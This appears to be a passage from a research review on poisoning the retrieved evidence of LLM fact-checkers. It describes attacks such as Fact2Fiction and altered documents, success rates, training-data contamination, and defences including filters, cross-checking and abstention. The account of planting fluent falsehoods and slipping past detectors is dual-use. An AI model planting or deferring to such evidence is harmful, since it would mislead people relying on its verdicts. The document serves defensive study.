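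At the 8% level, removing either use of the explanations lowered attack success by three to seven points. He et al. didn't test an attacker with no access to explanations, so the total value of explanations to an attacker is unknown. Withholding them would probably make a small attack less efficient, but it would also deprive readers of the reasons for a verdict, and an attacker using more text could still succeed.

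### Results with newer models

The Fact2Fiction paper describes its attack as effective regardless of the language model, but its results depend heavily on which model the system uses. At the 1% level, the attack reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts with GPT-4o-mini, 24.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 25.5% with DeepSeek-V3. Its lead over PoisonedRAG was nearly nine points with GPT-4o-mini but three or four with the other two models. At the 8% level, it still reversed about 46% of verdicts with either of those models. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the planted text for the attack on the GPT-4o-mini version of DEFAME, success rose to 50.9% at the 1% level and 70.6% at the 8% level.

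Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 638 claims about subjects such as politics, medicine and celebrities. They gave the verifier three documents per claim and replaced none, one, two or all of them with poisoned ones. The verifier chose among six labels, which were "true", "false", three degrees in between, and "uncertain". Even with clean evidence, the best accuracy was only 53.9%.

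The most damaging attack changed decisive facts in real documents and left the rest of the text looking authentic. When GPT-5.4 gave its verdict in a single step, its accuracy fell from 50.2% to 38.7% with one altered document and to 18.2% with three. Across all models, methods and amounts of poisoning, accuracy averaged 19.4% with altered documents and 24% to 26% with newly generated ones. Abdelnabi and Fritz had also found that rewriting real evidence did more damage than generating new sentences on Refuted FEVER claims.

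Because each false document replaced a genuine one, some of the loss may have come from missing evidence. The researchers also supplied the documents directly, so their results don't show how often a search would find the false ones. When all three documents are false, a verifier that follows its evidence will be wrong, so the test with one false document and two genuine ones is a fairer measure of resistance.

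No evidence-poisoning test on FEVER or AVeriTeC appears to have used the strongest models available in October 2026. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a test of poisoning detection on documents derived from FEVER, but only about 15 of the 100 samples are poisoned, so each one changes the detection rate by almost seven points. The documents also include the verdict, which makes the task quite different from ordinary FEVER.

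### Memory as a protection and an obstacle

A verifier with the right parametric knowledge can reject a planted falsehood. Wang and colleagues suggest that this knowledge helped their models when all three documents were false, but they didn't measure its effect. In three-quarters of those conditions, accuracy was below the 17% expected from random guessing among six labels, so any protection was usually weak.

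*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared false claims that a model could easily reject from memory with subtler distortions of news stories. The researchers fabricated supporting evidence and asked models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. When the evidence was refined over several rounds, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.19 to 2.86 for the easy claims and from 1.94 to 3.91 for the subtle ones. Memory kept belief in the easy claims lower, but their ratings rose almost as much (1.67 points against 1.97). Cruder fabricated evidence hardly affected GPT-5, so a model that resists simple planted text may still be misled by more carefully written evidence.

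Across the seven models tested, belief in false claims rose by an average of 93.0%. This figure measures the increase in belief, not the share of claims the models accepted. Some increase may be reasonable, because the models received only supporting evidence and had no other source to compare it with.

A model can't use what it learned in training to check claims about something invented later. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews of it. Several chatbots then recommended the product. The investigators only had to add pages to the web, and an invented product, like an NEI claim in FEVER, has little genuine evidence against it.

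The same reliance on memory can make a verifier reject a true update. Suppose a model was trained before Simona Halep first won Wimbledon in July 2019, and assigns a probability of only 5% to the claim that she has won it. It is then given a report of her victory, which it treats as five times as likely to appear if she won as if she didn't. The odds rise from 1:19 to 5:19, a probability of about 21%, so the model wrongly rejects the claim, although the same response would be right if the report were forged.

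A second independent report of the same strength would raise the odds to 25 to 19, a probability of about 57%, and change the verdict. If the second report copied the first, it should not change the odds. An attacker therefore benefits if the verifier counts several planted pages as independent sources.

None of these studies measures how often models reject genuine updates. The closest measure is Sun and colleagues' correction rate, which covers claims that a model got wrong from memory. But correcting a mistake may be easier than replacing a fact that used to be true and that the model learned from many sources.

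### False evidence in the training data

Qazi and colleagues tested whether false evidence can harm a verifier during training. They used two collections of real claims with evidence from web reports: RAWFC, which has three labels, and LIAR-RAW, which has six. They generated and released 58,385 adversarial sentences, five for each training claim. These made up 3.1% of the training evidence for RAWFC and 7.4% for LIAR-RAW.

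The content of the planted evidence depended on the claim's label. False claims received sentences that appeared to confirm them, for example by attributing support to experts. True claims received denials, alternative explanations or statements that no evidence existed. Partly true claims received one-sided evidence that pushed them towards an extreme. For the true claim that Amazon had asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors and seasonal workers, a planted sentence stated that any such support went only to full-time corporate employees.

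The verifier was DeBERTa, a much smaller model than those in the tests above. It was trained on contaminated evidence but tested on clean evidence, so the results don't show how it would respond to a false sentence while checking a claim. One possible reason for the damage is that true claims kept their labels even when planted sentences contradicted them. The verifier could have learned to associate contradictions with true claims, which would mislead it on clean evidence.

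Qazi and colleagues first measured the damage in single training runs with two retrievers and three limits on the number of sentences retrieved. On RAWFC, F1 fell by between 1.1% and 15.2% of its original value. On LIAR-RAW, it fell by between 11.9% and 46.9%, and planted text made up as much as 35.2% of the evidence retrieved for the training claims. The researchers attribute the greater damage on LIAR-RAW partly to its finer labels. But its training evidence contained more than twice RAWFC's share of planted text, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

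These losses don't predict how much accuracy a language model would lose on FEVER, because a model used without further training would never learn from the contaminated examples, and FEVER's evidence comes from an edited encyclopedia. Fluent false text can rank highly in a search and pass filters designed to catch gibberish, and this is the result most likely to carry over. Wikipedia offers limited protection, since Qazi and colleagues cite a demonstration that someone could contaminate widely used web datasets, including saved copies of Wikipedia, for under $60.

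### Filtering the retrieved evidence

Liu and colleagues surveyed 53 attacks, 13 of them on evidence. By 2025, published defences addressed only 13 of the 53, and only two of the attacks on evidence. These counts don't measure how well the defences work. Of the two evidence attacks with defences, one removes details from the gold evidence and the other adds irrelevant search results, so neither plants a falsehood. Atanasova and colleagues countered the first with training on incomplete evidence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes newer attacks that try to change a model's viewpoint or reasoning, not just a single factual answer.

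Quin+ deals with irrelevant search results by combining retrieval based on matching words with retrieval based on similarity of meaning. A page that shares words with the claim but has little to do with it should then rank lower. Liu and colleagues report better ranking and verification accuracy, but don't give the size of the gain or the effect on clean evidence. Their test added ordinary web pages and didn't include an attacker who could adapt to the defence. Hybrid retrieval would probably help less against planted text, which an attacker can write to resemble the claim in both words and meaning.

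Qazi and colleagues designed their own defence, GLAD, to remove false sentences after retrieval. It looks for sentences that differ from the rest of the retrieved evidence in meaning and vocabulary, then keeps the ten least suspicious of 20. They compared it with TrustRAG, which groups the retrieved texts by similarity and removes the group it considers suspicious. The table gives the verifier's F1, averaged over five training runs:

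| Dataset and retriever | Clean | Contaminated | TrustRAG | GLAD | GLAD on clean evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 | 0.236 | 0.270 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 | 0.239 | 0.269 |

GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the lost performance on LIAR-RAW. On RAWFC, the original losses were about as large as the variation between training runs, so the apparent recovery is weaker evidence that GLAD helps. On clean evidence, GLAD reduced performance by at most 0.012, which is also within that variation.

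GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, but discarding ten of the 20 sentences at random would have removed about half. Its results on clean evidence suggest that the verifier did not need the genuine sentences that GLAD also discarded. That may not hold for claims that depend on one particular sentence, as most FEVER claims do. RAGDefender, an older filter with a reported detection accuracy of 94% against less natural text, caught only 27% to 38% of these fluent planted sentences.

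He and colleagues tested the clustering method behind TrustRAG against Fact2Fiction at the 1% level. It reduced the share of reversed verdicts from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact. They call current defences ineffective, which seems too harsh for a method that prevented about two in five reversals, but they don't report its effect on clean evidence. Rewording the claim before the system checked it lowered the share only to 39.4% on both systems.

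Such filters probably work best when most of the retrieved evidence is genuine. GLAD treats the largest group of sentences with similar vocabulary as legitimate, but that group could consist of planted text. At the 8% level, Fact2Fiction's passages made up 95.1% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved. An outlier filter might then remove the few genuine texts.

None of these filters was tested against an attacker who knew of the defence and adapted to it. Qazi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such an attacker could make false sentences resemble the surrounding evidence more closely. Shah cites a certifiable defence for systems that answer from retrieved text. Such a defence offers a mathematical guarantee, which can hold even against an informed attacker, but only if the attack stays within stated limits.

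### Recognising generated text

Another approach is to look for signs that a machine wrote the evidence. Some detectors remove passages with unusually high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This can catch garbled text or strange instructions. However, when He and colleagues compared Fact2Fiction's passages with genuine evidence, the scores overlapped substantially, so a threshold strict enough to remove most planted text would also remove genuine evidence. They designed their attack without knowledge of a particular threshold, so an attacker who knew the threshold would probably have no more difficulty.

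Detecting machine-written text, even perfectly, would not establish whether the text is true, because a machine can write a true summary and a person can write a false one. The altered documents in the tests by Wang and colleagues are a further problem for detection because most of their text comes from genuine sources.

### Comparing sources

Cross-checking should help when a false document conflicts with genuine ones. Wang and colleagues compared a single verdict with three more elaborate methods. RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim before judging it, SAFE checks individual facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in stages. The table gives accuracy when one or all three of the documents contained altered facts:

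| Method | GPT-5.4, clean | GPT-5.4, one altered | GPT-5.4, all altered | DeepSeek, clean | DeepSeek, one altered | DeepSeek, all altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 50.2% | 38.7% | 18.2% | 52.7% | 39.2% | 8.8% |
| RAFTS | 51.7% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 49.8% | 31.5% | 12.2% |
| SAFE | 49.2% | 16.8% | 4.4% | 46.2% | 27.1% | 5.6% |
| STEEL | 53.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% | 52.5% | 30.6% | 9.4% |

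With one altered document, all three methods did worse than a single verdict. RAFTS with GPT-5.4 dropped particularly sharply, but on a measure that gives partial credit for nearby labels, it fell only from 82.5 to 61.4. Many of the new errors were therefore less serious than calling a false claim true. Building an argument for each side may have given the false document too much weight, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

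STEEL did much better against documents that told the verifier which verdict to give. When all three documents contained such instructions, GPT-5.4 was 42.8% accurate with STEEL and 1.9% with a single verdict. A method can evidently resist instructions without resisting false facts. STEEL didn't reduce GPT-5.4's accuracy on clean evidence, but with DeepSeek it processed about 45% more text for each correct verdict. The poisoned documents were the same for every method, so STEEL wasn't tested against an attacker who had adapted to it.

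Bi and colleagues tested ten search agents on product recommendations and found that cautionary instructions led them to verify more, but rarely to abandon a false product they had already accepted. The agents were less likely to recommend a false product when they searched and opened pages themselves than when they were given all the text at once. They were worse at recognising false evidence when the planted pages seemed to corroborate one another. Fact verification also needs genuinely independent sources, although its verdicts differ from shopping recommendations.

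Giving more weight to credible sources could prevent many copies of a false page from outweighing one reliable document, but a planted page can imitate an official report or attribute its statements to experts. A system needs to check who published the page, since its style and the names it mentions are easy to fake. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a useful test of how much the apparent source matters, in which the same false value is presented as an anonymous forum post, a trade review or an official audit, and nothing else changes. A rule that favours established sources could still lead a system to discount a true update that a smaller publication reported first.

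Wan and colleagues tried a related defence, in which a second model assesses whether the evidence seems intended to deceive and warns the verifier. They report that the warnings reduced changes in belief. The defence would also need testing on honest but one-sided evidence, because an advocate's report can be both persuasive and accurate.

### Declining to give a verdict

A verifier can also abstain when sources conflict or it can't establish their origin. This may prevent a reversal, but abstaining on a claim with a known answer still counts as an error. In DEFAME's test at the 1% level, Fact2Fiction reversed about 114 of the 269 verdicts and made about 36 more wrong in other ways, such as "not enough evidence". If DEFAME had abstained on all 114, the attack would not have led it to endorse any false claims, but it would still have had about 150 wrong answers.

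The clustering filter had a similar but smaller effect on DEFAME. The share of verdicts that were reversed fell by 16.4 points, but the share that were wrong for any reason fell by only 8.6 points, from 55.8% to 47.2%. So some of the verdicts that the filter kept from being reversed were still wrong. Removing suspicious evidence may have left the system with too little evidence to decide.

He and colleagues did not test abstention as a defence, so it is still unmeasured how much it would help or how much it would hurt performance on clean evidence. A fair test would vary how readily the system abstains and report both the false claims it endorses and the answerable claims it leaves undecided. It would also include an attacker who tries to make the system abstain, since someone protecting a false claim may be satisfied if the system no longer refutes it. Planting a few contradictory pages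 could be enough to achieve that.
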